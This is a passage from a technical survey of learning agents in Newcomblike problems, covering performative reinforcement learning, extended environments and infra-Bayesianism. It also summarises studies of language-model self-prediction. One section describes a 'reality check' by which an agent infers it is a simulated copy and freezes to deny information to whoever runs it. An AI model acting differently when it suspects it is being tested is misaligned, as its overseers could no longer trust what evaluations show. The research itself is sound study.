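- Its estimates are accurate in the limit. If the policy converges to some π, the estimates converge to q_π.

If such a learner's policy converges, the limit policy is strongly ratifiable on all states that the agent visits infinitely often. Suppose the limit policy takes action a with positive probability although action b is worth more. The estimates approach the true values, so from some point on the estimate for b exceeds the estimate for a by a fixed margin. Because the learner is greedy in the limit, its probability of taking action a then goes to zero, which contradicts the assumption.

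Q-learning meets the accuracy assumption if the environment responds continuously to the policy, the learner stores its estimates in a table, it tries every action in every state infinitely often, and its learning rates shrink suitably. Bell and colleagues prove the same for two related update rules, SARSA and Expected SARSA. The theorem also covers neural networks, but only if their estimates converge to the true values.

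In Newcomb's problem only p = 0 is ratifiable, because any policy with a higher p sometimes takes the action that is worth 1,000 less. So if a learner of this kind converges, it converges to two-boxing and earns 1,000 a round.

The outcome is better in "Guess the bit" with a hostile predictor, where the only ratifiable policy, tossing a fair coin, is also the best policy. Whichever guess the agent favours, the other one is worth more. If it favours neither and the predictor breaks ties with a fair coin, both guesses are worth one half. Bell and colleagues note that, more generally, only maximin policies can be ratifiable in a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the agent's policy and plays a best response to it.

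Kakutani's theorem implies that every Newcomblike decision process that responds continuously to the agent's policy has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, but there may be several. Suppose an opponent draws moves from the agent's own policy, and the agent earns 2 if both play a, 1 if both play b, and nothing otherwise. Always playing a and always playing b are both ratifiable, and they earn 2 and 1 respectively. Playing a with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, but earns only 2/3 on average. The theorem does not determine which of these policies a learner will reach.

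Requiring ratifiability can reduce the agent's reward by much more than it does in that game. Bell and colleagues describe a problem with two actions. If the agent's policy takes the first action with probability p, the agent loses 100(p − ½)² whichever action it takes, and the first action also gives a reward of 1. The best policy has p = 0.505 and an average reward of about 0.5 a round. But the first action is better by 1 at every p, so the only strongly ratifiable policy has p = 1, where the agent loses 24 a round.

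The condition is weaker for a learner that stops exploring, because only the actions it still takes must have the same value. Every deterministic policy meets this condition. An agent that one-boxes early and then never tries two-boxing can therefore keep one-boxing indefinitely. It does well because it has stopped collecting the evidence that would lead it to switch.

### Learners that never settle

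A learner may never reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. An ε-greedy agent puts probability 1 − ε on one action, so once ε is small it can't toss a fair coin. In "guess the bit" it therefore has no policy to converge to, and it switches from one guess to the other each time its estimates change order. In each round the predictor reads a nearly deterministic policy and sets the bit against it, so the agent's expected payoff is only ε. This holds even if the agent guesses 0 half the time over a long run, in which case an observer who saw only the frequency of each guess might think it had found the best policy.

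Softmax agents can learn to choose between two actions with equal probability, but on some problems they fail to converge. Bell and colleagues constructed one such problem, the "Repellor Problem", which has three actions and whose only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each with equal probability. Each action's value rises with the probability of the next action in a cycle. Near the even mixture, it also rises about five times as steeply with the action's own probability. If chance makes the agent slightly more likely to take one action, that action becomes more valuable, and the agent becomes even more likely to take it. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax agent almost surely never converges on this problem if it explores infinitely often, uses the same learning rate for every action and lowers its temperature to zero. The even mixture earns about 2 a round, while any policy that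 gives some action a probability below one quarter earns at most one third.

In one of their simulations, a traveller earns 10 by avoiding Death, 0 by meeting him in Damascus and 5 by meeting him in Aleppo. If the traveller and Death each go to Aleppo with probability q, the traveller earns 10 − 5q on average by going to Aleppo and 10q by going to Damascus. These are equal at q = 2/3, which is the only strongly ratifiable policy and also the best one, with a value of about 6.7.

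In round n the softmax learner's temperature was n^(−α), so a higher α meant faster cooling. Bell and colleagues counted a run as a success if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds. A traveller who always went to Aleppo would value it at 5. They made 20,000 runs at each value of α, in steps of 0.025, and 510,000 runs at each value between 0.5 and 0.55, in steps of 0.005, where the success rate had a kink that they don't explain. The learner converged reliably if it cooled slowly enough.

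Another simulation used rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who samples moves from the agent's own policy. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The best policies always play the same move, because every round is then a draw. None of them is ratifiable, since an agent that always plays rock faces an opponent who always plays rock, and would gain by playing paper. The only ratifiable policy plays each move one time in three, which earns (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3 a round on average, the lowest of any policy.

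Bell and colleagues plotted five runs of a softmax learner and five of an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01, and neither kind settled. The ε-greedy learners switched from playing mostly one move to playing mostly another, and each cycle lasted longer than the one before, so even the share of rounds in which they had played rock kept fluctuating. Bell and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that no convergence is possible in this game, but five runs of each learner are weak evidence.

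For learners that become nearly deterministic in each round, they prove some limits on how often each action can occur in the long run. These results cover only problems with a single state. Call an action frequent if its share of rounds converges to something above zero. All frequent actions must earn the same when the agent always plays them. If there are several, then for each of them some other action must do at least as well while the agent is mostly playing the frequent one, since otherwise the agent would have no reason to leave it. An action that the agent keeps exploring but plays in a vanishing share of rounds must look no better than the frequent actions while the agent plays at least one of them, or must earn less than they do when the agent plays it all the time. (This last result assumes that almost all of the exploration happens while the agent mostly plays a frequent action.)

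In Newcomb's problem, these conditions exclude any long-run mixture of the two actions, because always one-boxing and always two-boxing earn different amounts. But they allow a surprising outcome for an ε-greedy learner whose estimates are plain averages of past rewards. While the learner is one-boxing, its occasional trials of two-boxing pay 1,001,000, so its estimate for two-boxing rises until it overtakes the estimate for one-boxing. The learner then switches to two-boxing, the predictor reads the new policy and leaves the box empty, and the learner gets 1,000. This result pulls the average for two-boxing back below the estimate for one-boxing, and it takes about a thousand more trials of two-boxing to raise it above again. The policy never converges, as the main theorem requires, but as ε shrinks the learner one-boxes in almost every round.

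### Retraining after each deployment

Research on performative reinforcement learning starts from systems such as recommenders, whose users change their behaviour in response to the deployed policy. It seeks two kinds of policy, performatively stable and performatively optimal, and both have counterparts in Newcomblike decision processes. Performatively optimal policies correspond to those that Bell and colleagues call optimal.

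A policy is stable if it is the best policy in the environment it brings about. Stability is almost equivalent to strong ratifiability, which requires a policy to be ratifiable in every state. A strongly ratifiable policy takes only the highest-valued actions in every state, so it is optimal when the environment it brings about is held fixed, and therefore stable. A stable policy is ratifiable in every state it reaches, but it may take bad actions in states it never reaches. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is stable, but one-boxing is optimal because the environment depends on the policy.

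The model of Bell and colleagues seems to have a notion of equilibrium, although *Performative Reinforcement Learning* says it doesn't, on the grounds that the environment's response is random. The outcomes are random, but the policy determines their probabilities, and a ratifiable policy is an equilibrium in the same sense as a stable policy.

The standard way to look for a stable policy is repeated retraining. The designer deploys a policy, observes the resulting environment, finds the best policy for it, deploys that policy, and repeats. This fails in "guess the bit". Suppose a smoother predictor sets the bit to 1 with probability p, the agent's probability of guessing 0. If p starts at 0.9, the best response is to always guess 1. The predictor then always sets the bit to 0, so the best response becomes to always guess 0, and retraining alternates between these two policies forever.

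*Performative Reinforcement Learning* prevents such swings by subtracting a penalty, (λ/2)·Σ d(s, a)², from the reward, where d is the occupancy measure. The penalty is smallest when the agent spreads its actions evenly. In "guess the bit" it becomes (λ/2)(p² + (1 − p)²), and a short calculation gives the effect of one round of retraining:

new p − ½ = −(old p − ½)/λ, with p kept between 0 and 1.

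With λ = 2, retraining moves p from 0.9 to 0.3, then to 0.6, 0.45 and 0.525, converging to 0.5. With λ below 1, the swings grow until p alternates between 0 and 1.

The general convergence theorem makes the same smoothness assumption as the proof that a stable solution exists. Call the fixed multiples ε_r for rewards and ε_p for transition probabilities. In a problem with S states, retraining converges if

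λ > 12 · S^(3/2) · (2ε_r + 5S·ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

The distance to the stable point then shrinks geometrically. This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. For "guess the bit", with one state, γ = 0, ε_r = 1 and ε_p = 0, it requires λ above 24, although any λ above 1 works. For ten states, γ = 0.9 and ε_r = ε_p = 0.01, it requires λ of about two million. If no reward exceeds 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 10, so the penalty would far outweigh it and the agent would do little except spread its actions.

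The penalty also changes which policy is stable. In Newcomb's problem with λ = 10,000, retraining settles at p = 0.45, where the agent earns about 450,000 a round. This is far more than it would earn with the policy that is stable without the penalty, but only because the penalty happens to push the agent towards one-boxing.

In practice a much smaller penalty can be enough. The experiments used a grid in which one agent, the learner, steered a figure towards a goal, and other agents could override its moves at a small loss of reward. The learner retrained up to 1,000 times, with γ = 0.9. With λ = 1, retraining converged when the other agents responded smoothly to the learner's policy, but failed to converge when small differences in value could make them switch abruptly. When the learner had to estimate the new environment from sampled episodes, it ended up near the stable policy, and more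 episodes brought it closer.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* extends the convergence results to problems with too many states to list, provided that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) extends them to several learners whose interests are aligned in a technical sense. It shows that a stable equilibrium exists if the environment isn't too sensitive to their policies, and that learners who each follow their own gradient come close to one at some point during training.

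Mandal builds his mixtures from all the policies a learner has used. His algorithm adapts the standard Hedge method, which keeps a weight for each action in each state and multiplies it after every round by a factor that grows with the action's current value. This resembles a softmax agent whose policy changes slowly. The local stability gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, no matter how the environment responds.

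With only one state, local and global stability are the same, so over many rounds the learner does almost as well as any fixed policy would have against the same sequence of environments. In "guess the bit", at least one of the two values comes up half the time or more, so the learner earns close to one half or better, while the ε-greedy agent earns almost nothing. In Newcomb's problem, Hedge still leads to two-boxing because two-boxing does better in every environment the learner faces.

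### Giving values to whole policies

Most of these failures come from assigning values to actions. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work on learners that assign values to policies instead, and so converge to the best of the policies they consider. In Newcomb's problem, such a learner could one-box for a hundred rounds, two-box for a hundred, and compare the average rewards of 1,000,000 and 1,000. The learner has to consider randomised policies too where these matter. In "guess the bit", both deterministic policies earn 0, and a learner that tried only those would never discover that tossing a coin does better.

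This approach is slow. With 20 states and two actions in each, a table of action values has 40 entries, but there are more than a million deterministic policies. Each trial must also last long enough for the environment to respond to the policy being tested. The manufacturer of the self-driving cars, for example, would have to deploy cars that always drive carefully and wait for other drivers to notice.

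A gradient method avoids listing every policy. It calculates how the value changes when the policy changes slightly, and moves the policy in the direction of improvement. But the ordinary version treats the environment as fixed. In Newcomb's problem, it calculates that raising p, the probability of one-boxing, changes the value at a rate of −1,000, the difference between the two actions. It therefore moves towards two-boxing. The true rate is 999,000, because raising p also makes the million more likely.

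*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives the terms missing from the ordinary gradient for problems with many states. One term accounts for how rewards change with the policy, and the other for how transition probabilities change. In simulations, the paper's algorithm earned significantly more reward than methods designed for stability. Computing the extra terms requires a differentiable model of the environment's response, which a designer may not have.

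The algorithm's theoretical guarantee is weak. Under specific assumptions about the form of policies, rewards and transitions, the algorithm gets within about 1/(1 − γ) of the optimal value. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, values range from −1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γ), so the permitted error is about half the range.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, need no such model. Their algorithm deploys pairs of slightly different policies and compares the results, each in the environment that its own policy brings about. With p = 0.50 and p = 0.51 in Newcomb's problem, the values are 500,500 and 510,490, which gives the correct rate of 999,000. Chen and Huang prove that the algorithm approaches an optimal policy in polynomial time under three main conditions:

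- Rewards and transition probabilities respond smoothly to the policy, and so do their rates of change.
- Every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency.
- A bonus for randomising is strong enough to outweigh the environment's response to the policy.

The bonus rules out policies that are far from the best but that no small change improves. Because the bonus is part of the objective, the resulting policy is optimal for reward plus bonus and may randomise more than the original problem requires. The smoothness condition excludes the hostile predictor in "guess the bit" because that predictor's output jumps at one half.

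### Predictors that learn from past choices

Users and drivers don't respond at once to a policy they have never seen. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models each round's environment as depending on the deployed policy and the previous environment. It assumes that the previous environment's influence fades, so if the designer keeps deploying one policy, the environment settles into a limit that depends only on that policy. With a strong enough penalty of the kind used above, repeated retraining again converges to a stable policy.

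Retraining after every round can waste effort, because the environment is still adjusting to the last change. Rank and colleagues therefore also study deploying each policy for several rounds before retraining. Their own algorithm does this and combines the data from all those rounds. In their simulations, it converged much faster than the earlier methods.

All these methods hold the current environment fixed each time they retrain, so against a predictor that slowly adapts to the player, they would still rate two-boxing 1,000 higher at every step (apart from the effect of the penalty). A learner that treats the predictor's memory as part of the state can do better.

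The simplest such predictor fills the opaque box if the player one-boxed in the previous round. This is an ordinary Markov decision process with two states, one for each possible last action. Two-boxing adds 1,000 now, while one-boxing adds 1,000,000 in the next round, which is worth 1,000,000γ now. These amounts don't depend on what the player does in other rounds, so one-boxing is better whenever γ exceeds 0.001. Q-learning finds this policy if its table distinguishes the two states. If the learner doesn't track its last action, its table has only one row, in which two-boxing again looks better by 1,000.

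If the predictor has a longer memory, the agent must be more patient for one-boxing to be worthwhile. Suppose the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of one-boxing in the last n rounds. Each one-boxing choice then adds 1,000,000/n to the expected reward in each of the next n rounds. With a memory of 100 rounds, one-boxing gives the higher discounted return if γ is above about 0.09. With 1,000 rounds the threshold is 0.5, and with 10,000 it is about 0.91.

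Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, uses this effect to argue that Newcomb's problem is much less special for a learning agent. If the predictor learns from the agent's choices, the agent can discover that one-boxing for long enough causes the predictor to fill the box. One-boxing is then the right choice on causal grounds, and the agent needs no special decision theory. If the predictor analyses only the agent's source code, Kosoy expects the agent to learn to two-box.

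One objection is that this leaves out agents that care little about the future. An agent with a very low γ two-boxes in every round, yet it might wish it were an agent that predictably one-boxes. Kosoy answers that if the predictor's first guess doesn't depend on the agent, such an agent prefers to two-box, since it values the extra thousand now above the million later. She also regards patient agents as the interesting case, because an agent that starts out ignorant needs time to learn.

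The argument also doesn't cover an agent that meets a predictor only once, or for the last time. Its choice can't affect any later round, so it has no causal reason to one-box, and a predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty. If both sides know which round is last, the same reasoning can extend to earlier rounds. The final box will be empty whatever the agent does before then, so one-boxing in the second-to-last round can't help either, and so on back to the first. This depends on the predictor's foresight, because a patient agent facing a predictor that just expects it to repeat its last action one-boxes in every round except the final one.

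Kosoy responds to the one-shot case by asking how the agent could know that the predictor will be right the first time. If it learned this by meeting many other predictors, it would also have learned that one-boxing leads to full boxes. This argument works if the earlier predictors responded to choices that the agent could vary and observe. She concedes that a predictor that responds to the probability of one-boxing is harder to learn about. The agent sees which action it took and what it received, but it learns almost nothing from a single round about what would have happened if it had one-boxed with a different probability.

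## Environments that run the agent on hypothetical histories

The predictor in Newcomb's problem needs to know only how the agent chooses between two boxes. Other environments depend on more of the policy, including what the agent would do in situations it never encounters. Alexander and colleagues call an environment *extended* if it can run a copy of the agent on any history, real or invented, and base its outputs on what the copy does. The environment that tests a copy with a lost wallet is one example. Alexander and colleagues revised their 2021 paper several times before a journal published it in November 2022, narrowing some of its claims.

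In their formal model, the environment moves first. It outputs a percept, which consists of a reward and an observation, and the agent answers with an action. Write xₙ for the nth percept and yₙ for the nth action. A policy π gives an action after every history that ends in a percept:

yₙ = π(x₁y₁ … xₙ).

An ordinary environment μ computes the next percept from the history alone. An extended environment also takes the policy as an input:

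xₙ₊₁ = μ(π, x₁y₁ … xₙyₙ).

Both functions are deterministic. An agent built for ordinary environments can run unchanged in an extended one, because it still only receives percepts and returns actions.

An extended environment tests a copy of the agent, which makes it more powerful than an environment that can only rewind itself. If an environment restored its own earlier state and then tried the agent on a different course of events, the agent would remember the first attempt, and that memory could change what it did in the second.

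### Three extended environments

After each action in "Ignore Rewards", the environment runs a copy of the agent on the real history with every reward replaced by 0. The agent earns 1 if its action matches the copy's, and −1 otherwise.

An agent that always takes action 0 earns 1 at every step, because its copy always takes action 0 too. A simple learner does worse. It takes whichever of the actions 0 and 1 has earned the larger total so far. It breaks ties by taking the action it has used less often, or 0 if it has used both equally often. With the rewards erased, the totals always tie, so the copy chooses based only on how often the agent has used each action.

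| Step | Learner's action | Copy's action | Learner's reward | Reward of the agent that always takes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The learner keeps taking an action that has been rewarded, but the copy soon switches to the other action, and the learner then loses all the reward it had gained. Its total reward returns to zero after steps 2, 6, 12, 20 and so on, so its average reward approaches zero.

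To do well in this environment, an agent has to act as if it had never been rewarded. Alexander and colleagues point out that this is close to a paradox, since an agent that worked out the rule and followed it would be ignoring rewards because it had been rewarded for doing so. The formal definition resolves this by comparing the agent's action with that of a copy that sees only rewards of 0. The copy has no evidence for the rule, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if the copy happens to choose the same action anyway.

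"Reverse History" runs the copy on the real history in reverse order, and again gives a reward of 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. To do well, the agent has to act as it would if everything had happened in reverse. For example, an agent might start with 0 and then always take the opposite of its most recent action. In the reversed history, the most recent action is always the agent's first one, 0, so from step 2 onwards the copy always takes 1 and the agent matches it only every other step.

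In "Incentivize Learning Rate", the copy sees the real history but has half the agent's learning rate. The agent therefore has to act as if it learned half as fast. Suppose a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.2 starts with estimates of 0 for one action and 0.15 for another. If it tries the first action and gets a reward of 1, its estimate for that action rises to 0.2 (ignoring future rewards), and it prefers that action. The copy's estimate rises only to 0.1, so the copy still prefers the other action.

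In this environment, an agent's reward depends on more than its policy. A program might have a setting labelled "learning rate" that has no effect. Halving it would change nothing, so the agent would earn 1 at every step. Another program with the same policy but a working setting could earn less. Alexander and colleagues noted in the 2021 version that the example needs a more practical framework than their formal definition.

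### The proposed measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its performance over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Alexander and colleagues apply the same formula to extended environments and propose the result as a measure of self-reflection:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the total reward that π earns in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The sum covers only computable environments in which every computable agent's total reward lies between −1 and 1. The three examples above don't meet this condition because their rewards never stop, but discounting later rewards would fix that.

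The weights have to favour some environments over others because, as Alexander explains in *Extended subdomains*, every agent would get the same score under a uniform distribution. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and nobody knows how to identify a neutral one. Changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents. K also can't be computed exactly, so the measure serves as a definition but can't be used as a test.

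Alexander sees these weights as an advantage for testing social skills. Such a test needs another intelligent player, and an ordinary environment with one built in would have a very long program and so almost no weight. An extended environment can use a copy of the agent as the other player, which keeps the program short. In one of his examples, the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy that trains twice on every move.

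The measure can separate agents that behave identically in every ordinary environment. Suppose one agent always takes action a. Another does the same, except that it would take b after a particular history in which it had already taken b. That history can never occur, because the agent never takes b. An extended environment can run a copy of the agent on that history before the game starts and give a reward of 1 if the copy takes a and 0 if it takes b, so the first agent gets 1 and the second gets 0.

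### From a high score to self-reflection

Alexander and colleagues argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well on average in extended environments. They compare this to a game whose rules depend on what is in a box, where a player who looks inside has an advantage. In an extended environment, the agent itself takes the place of the box.

Their example "Tempting Button" supports the argument. The agent moves through rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. In a room with a button, the agent gets a reward of 1 for pressing it and −1 for leaving it alone. In a room without one, the agent's action makes no difference, and it gets −1 if it would have pressed a button in that room and 1 if it would not. An agent that presses every button averages −0.5 per step, while one that never presses any averages 0.5. As in Newcomb's problem, the tempting action always gives a higher reward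 when the agent faces the choice, but an agent that would take it gets less reward overall.

Standard learners did badly over 100,000 steps. Q-learning averaged −0.45 per step, and three neural-network methods averaged −0.47 (DQN), −0.50 (A2C) and −0.24 (PPO). An agent could in principle find the pattern in the other rooms by asking what it would do if there were a button.

But an agent can do well in such environments without examining itself. One that never presses buttons earns 0.5 in "Tempting Button", and one that always takes action 0 earns 1 at every step in all three of the earlier environments. To correct for such luck, Alexander and colleagues paired each environment in their test library with an opposite in which the sign of every reward is reversed. The rewards of an agent that acts blindly then cancel out, and it scores 0.

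Even with the correction, a high score on Alexander and colleagues' library is not evidence of self-reflection. They also tested a crude agent that takes the first action that has never led to a punishment after the current observation, or action 0 if there is none. This agent has no model of itself, yet it scored higher than all four standard learners. They attribute the result to the simplicity of their library, which is a reasonable explanation.

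A related problem with the theoretical measure is that an agent can raise its score by getting better at ordinary tasks. The sum includes ordinary environments, because an ordinary environment is just an extended environment that ignores π. Comparing two agents that behave identically in every ordinary environment would be more informative, because the ordinary terms in their scores would cancel.

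Self-knowledge doesn't guarantee a good score either. In the game with actions a and b, even if the second agent knew exactly what it would do after the impossible history, it would still score 0, because the environment gives its only reward before the agent acts. The link between score and self-reflection could therefore hold only on average and for suitable weights. Alexander and colleagues argue for it informally, without a proof.

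### The reality check

Alexander and colleagues also propose a way to improve an agent's performance in some extended environments. The "reality check" turns a policy π into a new policy π_RC:

- If every past action in the history is the one π would have taken at that point, π_RC acts as π does.
- Otherwise, π_RC repeats π's first action, π(x₁), from then on.

A mismatch means the history can't be real. In the 2021 paper's description, the agent concludes that it must be a simulation and freezes to avoid giving information to whoever is running it. The real agent never freezes, because its history always fits its policy. Alexander and colleagues prove that π_RC and π behave identically in every ordinary environment, and that applying the check twice has the same effect as applying it once.

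The check helps because a frozen copy is easy to predict. With the check, the learner in "Ignore Rewards" earns 1, −1, −1, and then 1 at every later step. At step 2, the copy would take action 1, but the real learner takes action 0. From step 3 onwards, the copy's history contains an action it would not have taken, so the copy repeats action 0. The learner tries action 1 once, is punished, and takes action 0 from then on. Its average reward approaches 1 instead of 0.

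Such an agent doesn't have to discover anything about itself. The check changes what its copies do, which turns the environment into a simple one that rewards a fixed action, and the agent can learn that action in the ordinary way. Alexander and colleagues nevertheless regard checking one's past actions as a self-reflective process.

The check has no effect in "Tempting Button". The hypothetical history there differs from the real one only in the latest observation, so all its past actions still fit the policy and the copy never freezes. The check also has no effect in Newcomblike decision processes, which, as Alexander and colleagues describe them, consider only changes to the latest observation. It hurts the agent in an environment that punishes agents whose copies freeze. Alexander and colleagues consider such environments contrived and expect them to have little weight under a natural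 choice of programming language.

### Experiments with standard learners

In the January 2022 version of the paper, Alexander and colleagues report tests on a library of 25 extended environments and their opposites, all weighted equally. They ran each agent for 100,000 steps in every environment and repeated this with five random seeds. Rewards were always −1, 0 or 1.

| Agent | Score | Score with reality check |
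|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Crude rule (avoid punished actions) | 0.757 | 0.715 |
| Q-learning | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 |
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 |

The check improved all four standard learners, PPO by far the most, and made the crude rule slightly worse. The standard errors were all below 0.01. The test used only one configuration of each method, mostly with default settings, so the table doesn't show that A2C reflects on itself more than DQN does.

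Alexander and colleagues present these results as evidence for a conjecture from the 2021 version, that the check helps most good conventional agents on average across all extended environments, if these are suitably weighted. The final version limits the conjecture to environments that test the agent on histories that might be impossible for it. It also uses a harder test based on CartPole, a standard task in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced. The agent in effect had two joysticks that moved the cart in the same way. In one variant, it lost reward whenever it used a different joystick from the one it would have used if all its rewards had been 0. Another variant compared the agent with a copy that had half its learning rate.

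They trained DQN and PPO for 10,000 episodes, with and without the check, and repeated the experiment with ten seeds. The check significantly improved both methods in both versions. This supports the narrower conjecture but provides little evidence about self-reflection, because with a frozen copy the extra task only requires always using the same joystick.

### Later tests on language models

More recent experiments test whether language models can predict their own hypothetical behaviour. This is the ability that the measure is supposed to capture, although the experiments don't use extended environments. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so more accurately than other models trained to predict that behaviour. But when two decision rules fitted a situation equally well, models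 were barely better than chance at predicting which one they would use.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' predictions with their measured behaviour in nine evaluations of behaviours such as giving in to pushback. The correlation was 0.04 when models predicted their own behaviour without seeing the test items, and 0.24 when they could see them. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead predicted the models' behaviour just as well (0.28). Larger models showed no clear advantage in knowledge specific to themselves. Training a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour being predicted. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence for privileged self-knowledge mixed.

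An experiment by Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, resembles "Ignore Rewards" more closely. They gave two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, descriptions of applicants for things such as loans or promotions, and asked for a yes or no. They then removed race and gender from the descriptions and asked again. On a log-odds scale, the two answers differed by an average of 1.34 for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. When the models saw the full description but had to answer as if they didn't know the applicant's race and gender, the gap grew to 5.46 and 9.24.

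Christian and Mazor then let the models send questions to a fresh copy of themselves. When asked what they would have decided without the information, Qwen used the copy in 8 per cent of cases and GPT-4.1 in 35 per cent. A model that received an answer from a copy that hadn't seen the information mostly adopted it. The copy could therefore give the models an answer they had failed to imagine themselves. In an extended environment, only the environment has access to a copy of the agent, unless the agent can simulate itself.

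### What the agent has to provide

Extended environments require agents that can be copied, which is harder with practical learning agents than the formal definition suggests. Such an agent stores what it has learned in a table or a neural network, which it updates in a separate training step, instead of rereading its whole history before each action. To find out what the agent would do after an invented history, the environment has to train it on that history. Doing this to the real agent would alter it, so Alexander and colleagues let the environment create new, untrained copies. "Ignore Rewards" needs only one copy, which it trains alongside the real agent on the same actions and observations but with every reward set to 0.

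"Reverse History" requires much more computation. Each new event goes at the beginning of the reversed history, so the environment can't add it to a copy it has already trained and must train a new one from scratch at every step. A run of 100,000 steps therefore takes about five billion training steps. Of the 25 environments originally planned for the library, 23 had efficient versions, and Alexander and colleagues replaced the other two.

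Copies also have to behave like the original. Alexander and colleagues require agents to be "semi-deterministic", meaning that two copies with the same training always act the same way within one run of the program. Such an agent can still use random numbers if all copies read them from the same fixed list. An agent that writes to a shared file doesn't qualify, because a copy could change the file and so affect the real agent.

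Without this requirement, the scores could be misleading. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step ignores its rewards completely, but if its copy tossed a separate coin, the two would match only half the time and the agent would average 0 in "Ignore Rewards". With a shared list, they always match and the agent earns 1 at every step. However, the environment can also predict every random choice, so randomising no longer helps the agent against a hostile predictor.

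Shared randomness also changes Newcomb's problem. Alexander and colleagues wrote a repeated version in which the environment fills the opaque box according to what a copy of the agent does, and found that standard learners quickly learn to one-box. This is easy to learn because the copy reproduces the agent's action, including any exploratory one, so one-boxing always pays 1,000,000 and two-boxing always pays 1,000. Bell and colleagues found that value-based learners can converge only to two-boxing, but their predictor uses the probability of one-boxing instead of the action itself.

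Finally, the policy has to specify an action even after impossible histories. A program usually returns something when given such a history, even if its designer never considered the case. Finding out what a human would do is impractical. Alexander notes that a perfect genetic clone wouldn't be enough to predict a player's actions, because those actions also depend on a lifetime of experience.

### Pseudo-visibility

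*Pseudo-visibility* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021) describes how to use this idea to train computer game characters to behave as if they can't see the player. During training, the environment checks what a character would do if the player were erased from its view, and subtracts a penalty from its reward if the character's actual action differs. Unlike true invisibility, this lets the character weigh the penalty against other goals. A guard might ignore the player until the player gets close to the treasure, and then accept the penalty to protect it.

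The extra query can cause an error if the character uses a pseudo-random number generator. Choosing the real action advances the generator, so the same policy may give a different answer to the hypothetical question even if the player's presence makes no difference. Alexander and Pedersen suggest giving each policy its own generator and advancing it only during training.

Alexander and Pedersen also expect standard learners to struggle with the penalty, because these learners don't consider what they would do if the player weren't there. They propose adding that information to the observation. A program erases the player from the character's view, runs the character's policy on the result, and attaches the action it outputs to the character's actual observation. The character then only has to learn that departing from the attached action carries a penalty. They argue informally that this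 should improve learning, but they report no experiments.

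## Planning for the worst possible prediction

Extended environments run a copy of the agent, and most of the other predictors described so far also take the agent's policy as an input. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, represents a predictor without this input. Its agent considers a set of ordinary environments, one for each prediction the predictor could make, and chooses the policy whose worst-case value is highest. If the agent gets a large enough reward when the prediction is wrong, the worst case is usually the environment in which the prediction is right, so the agent acts as if the environment took its policy as an input.

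### Hypotheses that leave something open

Kosoy explained the motivation in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. Each hypothesis of a Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to everything the agent might observe. The usual guarantees about learning assume that one of these hypotheses is true, but the real world is normally too complicated for any of them to be true. Predictors make the problem worse, because an agent can't fully simulate an environment that contains something able to simulate the agent.

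An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it can describe one property of the world while leaving the rest open. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits. The hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 0" is the set of all distributions that make this certain, whatever the other bits are. The agent values a policy at its lowest expected value over the set, which is the maximin rule again. Writers on the subject imagine an opponent called Murphy, after Murphy's law, who picks the worst distribution for the agent. If the agent can bet on any bit at even odds, it bets that the even-numbered bits are 0 and declines the other bets, because Murphy would make it lose those.

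In Newcomb's problem, the agent can leave the prediction open in the same way. Its hypothesis contains one environment where the opaque box is full and one where it is empty. With the usual payoffs, this leads to two-boxing, because one-boxing could earn nothing and two-boxing earns at least 1,000. The hypothesis omits the predictor's accuracy.

### The Nirvana trick

Kosoy adds that fact by rewarding the agent for proving the predictor wrong. Each environment contains a fixed prediction. If the agent acts against it, the agent receives infinite reward and the game ends, an outcome Kosoy and Appel call Nirvana. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he avoids any environment where the agent has a chance of reaching Nirvana.

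The table compares this with other ways of treating a wrong prediction. Each entry lists the payoff if the predictor predicted one-boxing, then the payoff if it predicted two-boxing.

| Treatment of a wrong prediction | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Usual payoff | min(1,000,000, 0) = 0 | min(1,001,000, 1,000) = 1,000 |
| Zero reward | min(1,000,000, 0) = 0 | min(0, 1,000) = 0 |
| Infinite reward | min(1,000,000, ∞) = 1,000,000 | min(∞, 1,000) = 1,000 |
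| Excluded | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

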